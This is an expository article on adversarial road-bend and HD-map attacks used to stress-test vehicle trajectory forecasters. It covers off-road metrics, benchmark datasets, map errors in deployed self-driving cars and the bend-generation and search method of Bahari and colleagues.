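# Adversarial road-shape and map attacks on vehicle trajectory forecasters

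## What a trajectory forecaster reads, predicts and is scored on

A trajectory forecaster is a model, now usually a neural network, that predicts where a vehicle will be over the next few seconds. Self-driving cars use one to predict the motion of the vehicles around them. Its inputs are the vehicle's recent motion, the nearby traffic and a high-definition (HD) map, which gives lane centrelines, road boundaries and other features to roughly decimetre precision. Researchers have run adversarial tests on these forecasters, searching for deliberate changes to an input that make the model fail. Some tests add a bend to the road ahead of a vehicle. Others change the map given to the forecaster but leave the real road as it was. Several forecasters whose predictions almost never leave the road on their benchmarks often leave it in these tests.

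In a typical self-driving car's software, perception turns camera, lidar and radar data into a list of tracked objects, and planning chooses the car's own path. *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes forecasting as "bridging perception and planning". *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) calls predicted futures the primary inputs to motion planning. If the forecaster wrongly predicts that an oncoming car will go straight off the outside of a bend, the planner will treat the lane as empty when the car is about to enter it.

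Benchmarks mostly test the forecaster separately from the rest of this chain. In *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) criticize the usual tests for assuming perfect input from perception and for scoring in open loop, comparing the prediction with a recording without letting any planner act on it. Nearly all the numbers in this field come from such tests.

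Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, write the task as a function:

$$z = g(h, S, a)$$

Here $h$ is the observed history of the vehicle whose trajectory is predicted, $S$ is the scene (the map around it), $a$ is the status of the surrounding vehicles, $g$ is the forecaster, and $z$ is the predicted trajectory, a list of future positions. Besides positions, the history often includes speed, heading, yaw rate or acceleration.

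Most forecasters work in coordinates centred on the vehicle, with the x-axis pointing forward and the y-axis to the left. If the vehicle has been driving straight, its past positions lie along the x-axis, and the lane points of a left-hand bend ahead curve towards positive y. Some models instead use a Frenet frame, which measures distance along a lane centreline and sideways offset from it.

To train a forecaster, developers take a few seconds of logged traffic, hide the last part, and train the network to reproduce it. The recording already contains the correct answers, so they don't have to be labelled separately.

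### The map as an image and as lists of points

The network receives the map $S$ in one of two forms. The first, a raster map, is a top-down image that can use colour to show lanes, pavements and other map features. A convolutional network slides small learned filters across this image. Its early layers respond to edges and stripes, and later layers combine those responses into a summary of the road layout.

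A vector map stores road geometry as coordinates. *Argoverse* (Chang, Lambert and colleagues, 2019) stores each lane centreline as a polyline, an ordered run of short straight segments, along with identifiers of the lane segments that precede and follow it. Bahari and colleagues stack all the lane points into one matrix with a row $(s_x, s_y)$ per point. A 100 m centreline with a point every metre needs about a hundred coordinate pairs, whereas an image of a 100 m square at 10 cm per pixel has a million pixels.

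Two kinds of network process the vector form. A graph network treats pieces of lane as nodes and their connections as edges. Each node repeatedly combines its features with those of its neighbours, so information about a bend can travel back along the lane to the vehicle's position. LaneGCN, a frequently tested forecaster from 2020, builds such a lane graph and combines it with attention, a learned weighted average over other elements of the scene. The other kind of network uses attention throughout. In the model that Abouelazm and colleagues build on, a small network processes each point of a polyline separately and then pools the results into one feature vector per lane piece. The map pieces exchange information with their 36 nearest neighbours, and the vehicles then take in information from the map pieces through a second round of attention over up to 144 neighbours. Information flows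 only from map to vehicle, because traffic does not change the road.

The same survey of a district can yield both forms. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) describes human annotators drawing points, polylines and polygons over a base image at 10 cm per pixel, with a tolerance of one pixel. Software then converts chosen layers of the result into binary images.

A raster can show the network exactly where the road surface ends. *Stay on Track* (Hallgarten, Kisa and colleagues, 2023) defines a vector input that consists of centreline points and a matrix recording which lanes connect. This input doesn't mark the edge of the road, so a forecaster that uses it has to learn the road's width from examples, even though testers judge it against that edge.

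### Several futures, each with a probability

A vehicle approaching a junction may turn or go straight, and a forecaster that predicted only one path would have to choose between them or average the two into a path across the kerb. Forecasters therefore output $K$ candidate trajectories, called modes, where $K$ is commonly six. Many also assign each mode a probability, usually with a softmax, which turns raw scores into positive numbers that sum to one.

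Abouelazm and colleagues apply their distance penalty only to the mode closest to the recorded future, which keeps the modes from collapsing onto one another. A separate classification term trains the network which mode to rate as likely. This kind of distance penalty does not directly constrain where the other modes go, so some other part of the design has to keep them on the road.

Some forecasters do not give probabilities for their predicted modes. This was true of two of the three networks that Bahari and colleagues tested, so they scored each of those on the mode nearest the true path. They scored the third, LaneGCN, on its most probable mode. Scoring the nearest mode is more lenient because it uses the true path to choose the prediction.

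### Distance from the true path

Write $y_t$ for the vehicle's true position at future step $t$, and $z_t^k$ for the position that mode $k$ gives. Over $T$ steps the average and final displacement errors are

$$\mathrm{ADE}_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert z_t^k - y_t\rVert, \qquad \mathrm{FDE}_k = \lVert z_T^k - y_T\rVert,$$

both in metres. With several modes, benchmarks report the best one. The minimum FDE over $K$ modes, minFDE, is the smallest of the $K$ final errors. The definition of minADE varies: Chang and colleagues take the ADE of whichever mode has the smallest final error, which need not be the smallest ADE. The miss rate is the share of scenarios in which no mode ends within a set distance of the true end point. That distance is 2.0 m in Argoverse 2 and in the results table of the first Argoverse paper, although the text of the latter also mentions 1.0 m.

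minADE scores only the best predicted trajectory and ignores the rest. Chang and colleagues note that a forecaster with one good trajectory and five absurd ones gets the same minADE as one with six good trajectories. A planner cannot tell in advance which trajectory is the good one.

Displacement error also doesn't measure whether a prediction stays on the road. Ordinary lanes in Miami average 3.84 m wide, so a lane's edge is about 1.9 m from its centreline, and a prediction can end beyond that edge and still count as a hit. If a forecaster predicts a right turn and the driver turns left, its final point may be 20 m off even though every predicted point is on the road.

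### Whether the path stays on the road

The drivable area is the part of the map where a vehicle may be, and a predicted point outside it counts as off-road. Chang and colleagues include anywhere a vehicle can physically drive, even if illegally, so the area can include the shoulder. Their first measure based on this area was drivable area compliance, which is $(n-m)/n$ when $m$ of $n$ predicted trajectories leave the area at some point.

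Bahari and colleagues introduced the two rates that later work mostly uses. For $N$ scenarios with one scored trajectory each, let $o_{i,t}$ be 1 if point $t$ in scenario $i$ is off-road and 0 otherwise. Then the hard and soft off-road rates are

$$\mathrm{HOR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_t o_{i,t}, \qquad \mathrm{SOR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} o_{i,t}.$$

HOR is the share of scenarios with at least one off-road point. SOR is the share of points that are off-road, averaged over scenarios, so it cannot exceed HOR. Hallgarten and colleagues use a third measure, off-road probability (ORP), which covers all the modes. ORP is the total probability of the predicted trajectories with at least one off-road point, averaged over scenarios.

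Take three invented scenarios, each with two modes of 30 points.

| Scenario | More probable mode | Less probable mode | ORP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, no points off-road | 0.2, leaves the road | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6, 3 points off-road | 0.4, stays on the road | 0.6 |
| C | 0.7, 15 points off-road | 0.3, leaves the road | 1.0 |

If the tester scores the more probable mode, two of the three scenarios contain an off-road point, so HOR is 67%. The off-road shares are 0%, 10% and 50%, so SOR is 20%, and the mean ORP is 60%. If the tester instead scores the mode nearest the true path, and that is the on-road mode in both A and B, HOR falls to 33% even though the forecaster has not changed. Published off-road rates are therefore comparable only where the testers chose the mode in the same way.

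All of these measures are imprecise. They count a point 10 cm outside the drivable area the same as one far outside it. The Argoverse recordings track each object's centre, so a car can pass a test of centre points with half its body over the kerb. A sudden swerve into another lane can also pass, as Bahari and colleagues observed in some of their cases. The map also has errors. On unaltered Argoverse scenes, they attributed more than 90% of the few off-road predictions to noise in the drivable-area annotation. HOR is more sensitive to this noise because one wrongly marked patch of road can make a whole scenario count as a failure.

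### Three datasets

Most of the published tests run on three public collections of recorded traffic.

Argoverse 1, which Chang and colleagues released at the self-driving company Argo AI, contains 324,557 five-second sequences from Pittsburgh and Miami. Its map covers 290 km of lanes, including 204 km in Miami. The forecaster reads the first 2 s of each sequence and predicts the remaining 3 s. Since most cars at any moment are parked or moving at nearly constant speed, Chang and colleagues searched 1,006 hours of driving for vehicles at intersections, in turns, changing lanes or in dense traffic.

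Wilson and colleagues made the task harder in Argoverse 2, after scores on the first dataset had begun to level off. The forecaster now receives 5 s of motion and predicts the next 6 s. The dataset has 250,000 scenarios from six American cities, covering 2,220 km of distinct roadway. It represents the drivable area as a set of polygons instead of a grid of 1 m cells.

nuScenes is the work of nuTonomy, later Motional. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, published 1,000 scenes of 20 s each from Boston and Singapore, which puts driving on the right and on the left in one dataset. The standard prediction task, which *BEVTraj* (2025) still follows, gives 2 s of history and asks for 6 s. Phan-Minh, Grigore and colleagues (2019), in *CoverNet*, prepared their nuScenes samples by removing stationary vehicles and any vehicle that drove off the annotated map.

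| Dataset | History | Future | Predicted points | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 1 | 2 s | 3 s | 30 (10 Hz) | Pittsburgh, Miami |
| Argoverse 2 | 5 s | 6 s | 60 (10 Hz) | Austin, Detroit, Miami, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh, Washington |
| nuScenes | 2 s | 6 s | 12 (2 Hz) | Boston, Singapore |

These differences affect the off-road rates. One off-road point adds about 3% to a scenario's SOR on Argoverse 1 and about 8% on nuScenes. A longer horizon also covers more road, so the vehicle is more likely to meet a bend. At 10 m/s, it travels 30 m in 3 s and 60 m in 6 s.

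### Test roads that resemble the training roads

A forecaster's benchmark score comes from recordings that were not in its training set. This guards against plain memorisation, but much less against reliance on familiar kinds of road, because the street plans, lane widths and junction designs in the test set are largely those of the training set. Chang and colleagues took their training, validation and test sequences from separate parts of the same two cities, and Wilson and colleagues split their scenarios at random. In nuScenes, Zhong, Ni and colleagues (2022), in *Aware of the History*, counted trajectories from Boston's Seaport and Singapore's Queenstown in all three data splits. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (2025) reports that 39% of the training samples and 43% of the validation samples come from Singapore.

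On such roads a forecaster can do well with little use of the map. If a bend of radius $R$ begins at the vehicle's position and the forecaster extends the vehicle's straight path, the forecast is off by roughly $d^2/2R$ after a distance $d$. Over 30 m, the error is 0.9 m for a radius of 500 m, which leaves the forecast still inside the lane, and 4.5 m for a radius of 100 m.

Forecasters seldom need the map to stay on the road in Argoverse 1, as the baselines run by Chang and colleagues show. A constant-velocity model, which reads no map and predicts a straight line, stayed in the drivable area in 88% of scenarios. A simple recurrent network, also without a map, did so in 93%. That leaves perhaps one scenario in ten where reading the road keeps the prediction on it, so a forecaster could ignore many bends before its average error showed it. On Argoverse 2, when allowed a single prediction,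 the recurrent network even had a lower final error without map features (8.28 m) than with them (12.71 m). Wilson and colleagues found this surprising and took it as a sign that the baseline used the map poorly. Better networks do benefit from the map, but a good displacement error does not prove that a network does.

Averages also hide large errors on rare manoeuvres. Abouelazm and colleagues report that the most probable trajectory from their baseline forecaster had a final error of 5.60 m over the whole Argoverse 2 validation set. On left U-turns, which they say never occurred in training, the error was 30.34 m.

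The benchmarks estimate how well a forecaster does on traffic much like the traffic in the recordings, which is useful to a company that operates in those cities. But the estimate is almost no guide to performance on roads of other shapes, and collecting annotated recordings from every such road is infeasible. Bahari and colleagues instead used the scene attack, which redraws recorded roads with bends and looks for bends that make the forecaster predict a path off the road.

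## Choosing what to alter: the road itself or the map of it

The scene attack treats every added bend as part of the real road. Bahari and colleagues apply the same sideways shift to the lane points, the vehicle's past positions and the surrounding traffic, so the forecaster's inputs all describe one curved road. A driver on that road would follow the bend, so a correct forecast follows it too.

A tester can also change the map instead of the road. In *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map-Based Attacks*, Zheng, Ying and colleagues altered the nuScenes map around each vehicle and kept the vehicle's recorded path as the correct answer. Drivers do not see the map in another car's computer, so an error in it does not change where they go, and the forecast should hardly change either.

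Write $y$ for the recorded future, $T$ for the function that bends the road, and $\delta$ for an error in the map. The two tests then ask for different things:

$$g(T(h), T(S), T(a)) \approx T(y) \ \text{ (altered road)}, \qquad g(h, S+\delta, a) \approx y \ \text{ (altered map)}.$$

The pseudo-ground truth $T(y)$ is the recorded future trajectory $y$, bent by the same function as the road. The predicted trajectory must change with the road when the road itself is altered (equivariance), but stay the same when only the map is altered (invariance).

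The choice also determines which drivable area forecasts are scored against. The tester bends the drivable area along with the lanes when altering the road, but keeps the original when altering only the map. Scoring against a bent drivable area after altering only the map would mark a forecaster as off-road for correctly ignoring the false bend.

### The same inputs with two right answers

The argument in this part is an inference from how the two tests work, not a published result. Suppose a car has driven straight at 9 m/s with no other traffic. The map shows its lane continuing straight for another 5 m and then bending left. The lane shifts 2 m to the left over the next 10 m forward, then runs straight at about 31° to its original direction. Bahari and colleagues illustrate a bend of this shape, which a driver could take at up to about 9.3 m/s with their friction coefficient of 0.7.

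If the bend is real and the car keeps its speed, then after 3 s it will be about 25 m forward and 8 m to the left. If the map is wrong and the road is straight, it will be 27 m forward and not to the left at all. These end points are about 8.2 m apart. But $h$ and $S$ are the same in both worlds, number for number, so the forecaster returns the same prediction $z$ in both. For the final point of any single predicted path, the triangle inequality gives

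$$\lVert z - y_{\text{bend}}\rVert + \lVert z - y_{\text{straight}}\rVert \;\geq\; \lVert y_{\text{bend}} - y_{\text{straight}}\rVert \approx 8.2\ \text{m}.$$

Any forecaster given only these inputs will therefore have a final error of at least 4.1 m in one of the two worlds, about twice Argoverse's 2.0 m miss threshold.

Predicting several modes helps only in part. A forecaster could send one mode round the bend and another straight on, and its minFDE would then be close to zero either way. The probabilities, though, are also the same in both worlds. If the forecaster gives probability $p$ to the bend and $1-p$ to the straight path, its off-road probability is $1-p$ when the bend is real and $p$ when the map is wrong. The sum is always one. (A car that stopped before the roads part would stay on both, but nothing in its steady motion suggests that it will stop.)

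The best value of $p$ is the share of such situations in which the map is right, and the forecaster can learn that share only from its training data. Lambert and Hays (2021), in *Trust, but Verify*, point out that Argoverse and nuScenes contain no real map changes. Apart from annotation noise, nothing in these datasets would teach a forecaster that a mapped bend can be wrong. Training on false bends paired with the original straight futures would lower $p$, which would reduce errors on false bends but increase them on real ones.

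This conflict arises only when the wrong map shows a plausible road. Real lanes are seldom jagged, so if an error makes a centreline jagged, a forecaster can learn to smooth it and still follow real curves.

### Evidence that could break the tie

The self-driving car's sensors may be able to observe the road in question. Lambert and Hays trained networks to compare a rendered piece of map with camera or lidar data from the same place and decide whether the map was out of date. Real changes were too rare to train on, so they created training examples by deleting, adding or moving elements in correct maps. They kept more than 200 recordings with real changes for validation and testing. The networks detected real changes, but performed considerably worse on them than on synthetic ones. The method also assumes that the car knows its position accurately.

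*High Definition Map Mapping and Update* (2024) warns that a single drive shows only part of a street and can produce false alarms, which is a reason to pool observations from many drives. The survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) recommends combining the stored map with sensor data to cope with road closures and position errors, but notes that the extra processing slows the forecast.

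Other vehicles can also help a forecaster tell whether the road itself or only the map has changed. In the example above, a van 20 m ahead would be about 5 m further left on the curved road than on the straight one. Bahari and colleagues move surrounding traffic with the road, whereas Zheng and colleagues alter only the map. With a van in the scene, the two tests would therefore give the forecaster different inputs, and a forecaster that used the van's position well could pass both. The example has only one car on an empty road, so the forecaster has nothing else to compare with the map.

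Another option is to give the forecaster an estimate of how reliable each part of the map is. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction* (2026) attaches uncertainty about position and type to map elements and passes both to the forecaster. The forecaster could then give less weight to a doubtful bend. This works only if wrong elements have low confidence values, and an intruder who could rewrite a stored map could presumably rewrite those values too.

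Waiting also helps, because the car reaches the start of the bend in under 0.6 s, and soon afterwards its own past trajectory begins to show whether it is turning. But a planner may need the forecast before then.

Discarding the map would avoid the problem but make predictions less accurate. *Towards Collaborative Joint Perception and Prediction* (2026) cites experiments by Xu and colleagues in which curated HD maps consistently gave better predictions than maps built while driving or no map.

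### Where unfamiliar roads and wrong maps come from

The two cases differ in whether the map matches the road, regardless of which one changed. When roadworks move a lane, for example, the map becomes wrong unless someone updates it.

| Cause | Does the map match the road? | Does it take an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar city, accurate map | Yes | No |
| Roadworks or repainted lanes, map not updated | No | No |
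| Accurate map, car wrong about its own position | Not as the forecaster receives it | No |
| Errors in a map built from the car's sensors | No | No |
| Compromised map server | No | Yes |
| Markings designed to mislead cameras | No | Yes |

Real roads in unfamiliar places can also have unfamiliar shapes. Bahari and colleagues searched public maps of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico for roads that resembled their generated ones, using 20,000 squares of 200 m by 200 m from each place. In all four, they found locations where LaneGCN predicted a path off the road. These examples don't show how often LaneGCN fails in any of those places.

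Stored maps go out of date for ordinary reasons. *Mind the map!* (2023) mentions moved pedestrian crossings, remodeled junctions, and maintainers who save money by updating their maps only every few years. Lambert and Hays divided six American cities into 30 m squares to measure how often this happens. Over five months, lane geometry or a crosswalk changed in about 7 in 1,000 squares in Pittsburgh and 0.7 in 1,000 in Palo Alto. They estimated the chance of a car encountering a changed square at about 1 in 18,000, which is roughly one encounter per 540 km of city driving.

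That figure covers lasting changes on surface streets. Lambert and Hays say that temporary changes, often from construction, are far more frequent, and they would leave those to the car's object detection. But many changes would not affect a forecast much, such as a new crosswalk that doesn't move the lanes.

An accurate map also misleads a car that is wrong about its own position. With a heading error of 2.5°, a lane point 30 m ahead shifts sideways by 1.3 m, about two-thirds of the distance from the centreline to the edge of an ordinary Miami lane. *SD-RouteFusion* (2026), which forecasts a car's own path using an ordinary navigation map, reports that position errors and outdated maps both caused wrong routes in its data. It keeps these routes because such errors are "inevitable" in deployment.

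Building the map while driving removes the dependence on old surveys but introduces other errors. Cameras cannot see lanes behind a lorry, and many map builders still start from a stored map. *D2HDMap* (2026) combines sensor data with a stored record of drivelines. Its mean average precision, a score for how well the map elements match the true ones, fell from 44.8 to 38.8 under random position errors of 0.5 m. *NavMapFusion* (2025), which starts from a navigation map, sometimes left out parts of the road that were missing from that map, even though the sensors could see them. With more than 70% of the stored lines missing, it scored worse than with no stored map. An error in an old map can therefore carry over into a new one. To discourage this copying, *Uni-PrevPredMap* (2025) trains its map builder both with and without a stored map.

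An attacker could alter the map directly or by marking the road. Zheng and colleagues assume an intruder who can modify maps on the server from which cars download them. They also describe earlier work in which researchers computed small road markings that fooled a Tesla Model S's lane detection. If a car builds its own map, similar markings could add a false lane to the forecaster's input.

### Wrong and incomplete maps in operation

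On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car without passengers hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which the company submitted to the American road-safety regulator, lists four conditions that had to hold together for such a collision:

- the pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the driveable surface;
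- the perception system gave the pole a low damage score;
- the pole was in the car's intended path;
- there was no other object near the pole that the car would have avoided.

Nobody was hurt. Waymo updated the software and the map for all 672 affected vehicles, and a spokesperson described the problem to The Robot Report as "a mapping and software issue". The gap in the map contributed to a failure in the car's own driving. Waymo's account does not involve a forecast of another vehicle.

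A later Waymo recall concerns roads that had changed. In April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, attributes the incidents to the cars failing to recognise the zones, wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards, or both. It does not name the map as a cause, so the case is evidence only that deployed cars can mishandle roadworks.

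Companies testing automated vehicles in California file a report each time a car leaves autonomous mode, and these reports give a sense of how common map problems are. Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024), in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, sorted the reports for 2022 and 2023 by cause. They classed 682 reports from 2022 and 288 from 2023 as mapping discrepancies, about 7% of those with a known cause. Wrong estimates of other road users' behaviour or trajectories made up 24%, the largest share.

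These percentages are rough. Each company decides what to report, and Apple alone filed 73% of the 2022 reports and 49% of those for 2023. The classification relies on brief descriptions, which seldom reveal a root cause. Since each report has a single label, a bad forecast that began with a wrong map could be counted under either heading. The figures show that testers regularly encountered maps that didn't match the road, but not how often the mismatch caused a forecaster to fail.

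### Stress tests and attacks

A stress test exposes the forecaster to conditions that could arise without an attacker, and its importance depends on how often those conditions occur. Map errors can serve this purpose as well as bends in the road can. To imitate an old map, *Mind the map!* deletes half of the crossings and lane dividers, adds some false crossings and slightly warps what remains.

An attack needs someone with a motive and the right access. The most demanding version that Zheng and colleagues consider requires all the forecaster's parameters and access to the map server. In a weaker version, the intruder can only submit inputs to the forecaster and observe its predictions. This danger can't be estimated from how often maps go out of date, because an intruder chooses the location and searches for the most harmful error. Better server security would keep the intruder out, but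 it wouldn't correct an outdated map.

The scene attack is a stress test, despite its name. It searches adversarially for road shapes that cause failures, but a car can encounter a sharp bend that no attacker created. A failure on a bend found by the search matters more if the bend resembles a road that people could drive.

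## Generating an altered road that a driver could still follow

A forecaster's failure on an altered road is evidence of a weakness only if a driver could follow that road. No driver could follow a road that turned through a right angle within a metre, so no forecast for it could be correct. Bahari and colleagues try to keep their altered roads drivable by adding only simple bends to roads that someone has driven, and by slowing the car if a bend is too tight for its recorded speed.

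### Bending a recorded scene

The method changes one recorded scene at a time:

1. Move and rotate the scene so that the vehicle whose path the forecaster predicts is at the origin, facing along the x-axis.
2. Shift every lane point sideways by an amount that depends only on how far ahead it lies.
3. Apply the same shift to the past positions of that vehicle and of the traffic around it.
4. Undo the move and rotation from the first step.

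Let $p$ be a point on the original map, $p_0$ and $\theta$ the vehicle's current position and heading, and $Q_\theta$ a rotation by $\theta$. The altered point $\tilde p$ is then

$$s = Q_{-\theta}(p-p_0), \qquad \tilde s = \big(s_x,\; s_y + f(s_x - b)\big), \qquad \tilde p = p_0 + Q_{\theta}\,\tilde s.$$

The function $f$ gives the shape of the bend and is zero for negative inputs. The border $b$ is the distance ahead of the vehicle at which the change begins. Bahari and colleagues set it to 5 m in all their experiments. If the vehicle has been driving forwards, its past positions are all behind the origin, so the shift does not move them and they contain no information about the bend.

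This shift moves all points at the same distance ahead by the same amount, and it never moves two points to the same place. Lanes that joined before the change therefore still join afterwards, and the map's record of which lane leads into which remains valid.

The method also works on raster maps. Bahari and colleagues move each pixel's colour to the shifted position. If the image is aligned with the vehicle, all pixels at the same forward distance move sideways together. At 10 cm per pixel, a 2 m shift is 20 pixels. The shift leaves an empty strip at one edge of the image, which the tester can avoid by starting with a larger image and cropping it afterwards.

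### The three bends

Write $u = s_x - b$ for the distance past the border. The smooth turn is a single bend followed by a straight road in the new direction:

$$f_{\text{smooth}}(u) = \begin{cases} 0, & u < 0 \\ \alpha_2 u^{\alpha_3}, & 0 \le u \le \alpha_1 \\ \alpha_2\alpha_1^{\alpha_3} + \alpha_2\alpha_3\alpha_1^{\alpha_3-1}(u-\alpha_1), & u > \alpha_1 \end{cases}$$

Here $\alpha_1$ is the length of the bend, and $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$ control how sharp it is. The last line continues the road at the slope it has reached, so there is no kink where the bend ends.

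Bahari and colleagues illustrate the function with $\alpha = (10, 0.002, 3)$. Ten metres past the border, the sideways shift is $0.002 \times 10^3 = 2$ m and the slope is $0.006 \times 10^2 = 0.6$, an angle of about 31°. The earlier example of a road that might or might not match its map uses this bend.

The double turn subtracts a delayed copy of the smooth turn, which makes an S-shape:

$$f_{\text{double}}(u) = f_{\text{smooth}}(u) - f_{\text{smooth}}(u - \beta_2).$$

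With the same bend and a delay $\beta_2$ of 10 m, the road turns left for 10 m and back to the right for the next 10 m. It then runs parallel to its original course, 6 m to the left.

The ripple road is a wave:

$$f_{\text{ripple}}(u) = \gamma_1\big(1 - \cos(2\pi\gamma_2 u)\big), \qquad u \ge 0.$$

With the illustrated values $\gamma = (6, 0.017)$, the road swings 12 m to the left over 29 m and returns over the next 29 m. On Argoverse 1, a car at 10 m/s covers only 30 m in the forecast period, the first 5 m of which are before the border. The forecast ends before the road starts to come back, so the ripple works much like one long S-bend.

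Bahari and colleagues measure the strength of a bend as $3000\,\alpha_2$ for the smooth turn, 3000 times the corresponding parameter for the double turn, and $\gamma_1$ for the ripple. All three illustrated bends have strength 6, and the full setting is 9.

### Slowing the car to a feasible speed

A car of mass $m_c$ that takes a bend of radius $R$ at speed $v$ needs a sideways force of $m_c v^2/R$. Tyre friction can supply at most $\mu m_c g$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ is gravity. Setting the two equal gives the highest possible speed:

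$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{\mu g R}.$$

Bahari and colleagues calculate the maximum speed using $\mu = 0.7$ and the smallest radius anywhere on the altered road. If the car's recorded speed is higher, they slow down its past motion to match this limit. For example, a car recorded at a steady 14 m/s covers 28 m in its two-second history, but 18.7 m if slowed to 9.3 m/s.

The radius follows from the shape of the bend. On a road that was straight before, the curvature is

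$$\kappa(u) = \frac{|f''(u)|}{\big(1+f'(u)^2\big)^{3/2}}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{\kappa}.$$

For the illustrated smooth turn, $f' = 0.006u^2$ and $f'' = 0.012u$. The curvature peaks at 0.079 per metre, about 8.6 m past the border. The smallest radius is therefore 12.7 m, and the speed limit is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 9.81 \times 12.7} \approx 9.3$ m/s, or 34 km/h.

The same calculation for the other bends gives the values below. The rows for strength 9 assume that only the strength changes and the lengths stay as illustrated.

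| Bend | Strength | Steepest slope | Smallest radius | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth turn | 6 | 0.60 | 12.7 m | 9.3 m/s |
| Double turn | 6 | 0.60 | 8.3 m | 7.6 m/s |
| Ripple road | 6 | 0.64 | 14.6 m | 10.0 m/s |
| Smooth turn | 9 | 0.90 | 10.4 m | 8.4 m/s |
| Double turn | 9 | 0.90 | 5.6 m | 6.2 m/s |
| Ripple road | 9 | 0.96 | 9.7 m | 8.2 m/s |

The double turn is much tighter than the smooth turn it is made from. Its second half reaches full curvature just as the road returns to its original direction. At strength 9, the radius of 5.6 m is close to the tightest circle an ordinary car can drive, and the speed limit does not account for how tightly a car can steer.

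The speed limit rules out impossible driving, but it also allows cornering that most passengers would find alarming. A friction coefficient of 0.7 allows a sideways acceleration of 0.7 $g$, which is near the grip of tyres on a dry road. Most people corner far more gently. At 0.3 $g$, the limit for the illustrated smooth turn would be 6.1 m/s.

### Searching sixty bends per scene

For each scene, Bahari and colleagues look for the bend that pushes the most predicted points off the road. If $m$ is the share of predicted points outside the altered drivable area, they minimise the loss

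$$l = (1-m)^2.$$

The loss is 1 if the whole prediction stays on the road and 0 if all of it is off-road. Squaring doesn't affect which bend is selected, because the loss always falls as $m$ rises.

Suppose a car is driving at 9.3 m/s in the middle of a single lane 3.5 m wide, and the forecaster extends its path straight ahead. On the illustrated smooth turn, the lane edge crosses this path 14.6 m ahead. The last 15 of the 30 predicted points are then off-road, so $m = 0.5$ and $l = 0.25$. Bends like these can't cause off-road forecasts for very slow cars. At 4 m/s, a car would cover only 12 m in the three seconds, so even the same straight-line forecast would stay on the road.

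The search runs as follows:

```
best_loss = 1
best_scene = none
repeat 60 times:
    choose a bend type and its parameters
    bend the lanes, the drivable area and the traffic
    slow the past motion if it is above the speed limit
    run the forecaster on the altered inputs
    m = share of predicted points that are off-road
    loss = (1 - m)^2
    if loss < best_loss:
        best_loss = loss
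        best_scene = this altered scene
return best_scene
```

The pseudo-code in Bahari and colleagues' supplement omits the line that updates the best loss. As printed, it would return the last bend that caused any off-road point, which might not be the worst one. The update belongs in the code because they say the best loss determines the final scene.

This search is black-box, meaning it requires the forecaster's predictions but not its internal weights. Bahari and colleagues chose brute force, which tries a fixed set of parameter values, and compared it on LaneGCN with three more elaborate optimisers. Bayesian optimisation and the tree-structured Parzen estimator build a statistical model of which parameter values look promising. A genetic algorithm combines and mutates the best candidates found so far.

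| Search method | SOR | HOR | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 23% | 66% | 4.2 |
| Tree-structured Parzen estimator | 14% | 45% | 12.1 |
| Genetic algorithm | 14% | 45% | 25.0 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 13% | 40% | 17.5 |

Brute force found more failures than its fastest rival in about a third of the time. Bahari and colleagues attribute this to the other methods' larger search space, which covered continuous parameter values instead of a short list, and to the computing time those methods needed. The loss may also have contributed. Every bend that leaves the prediction on the road has a loss of exactly 1, however close it came to causing a failure, so these attempts give an optimiser no information about where to search next. A fixed list can also include the strongest bends from the start, and forecasters fail most on those.

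A scene counts towards the off-road rate (HOR) if any of the bends tried in the search makes the forecaster predict a path that leaves the road. LaneGCN's 66% is therefore the share of scenes for which the search found at least one such bend. Its failure rate on a randomly chosen bend would be lower.

Later researchers keep the three bends but change how they choose among them. Hallgarten and colleagues apply each type of bend to the left and to the right and report the worse result. Abouelazm and colleagues apply each type 18 times, at different strengths, to 100 scenes from Argoverse 2. Rahimi and Alahi (2024), in *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, use the bends on nuScenes and Argoverse 2 with 6 s forecasts. A car travelling at 9.3 m/s covers 56 m in that time, so most of the forecast lies beyond the illustrated smooth turn, on the straight road that follows it.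 *Path Diffuser* (2025) uses the bends outside forecasting, to test a traffic simulator on roads unlike its training data.

### Testing the roads with a lane follower

A forecaster's failure on an altered road counts against it only if a driver could have stayed on that road. To check this, Bahari and colleagues ran a rule-based model on the same scenes. The model follows the centre of the lane using model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short stretch of motion and carries out only the start of it. A simplified two-wheel model of a car limits the planned paths.

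The lane follower had an HOR of 0%, rounded to the nearest per cent, on the original scenes and on all three types of bend. Practically every altered scene therefore had a path that stayed on the road, starting from the vehicle's actual position and reduced speed. This doesn't make the lane follower a better forecaster, because it assumes that the vehicle will follow its lane, while real drivers also turn off, change lanes and park.

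Bahari and colleagues then removed the speed limit to measure its effect. They looked only at scenes where the car's recorded speed was above the limit, since the other scenes would not change.

| Model | HOR with the speed limit | HOR without it |
|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | 85% | 92% |
| Lane follower | 1% | 3% |

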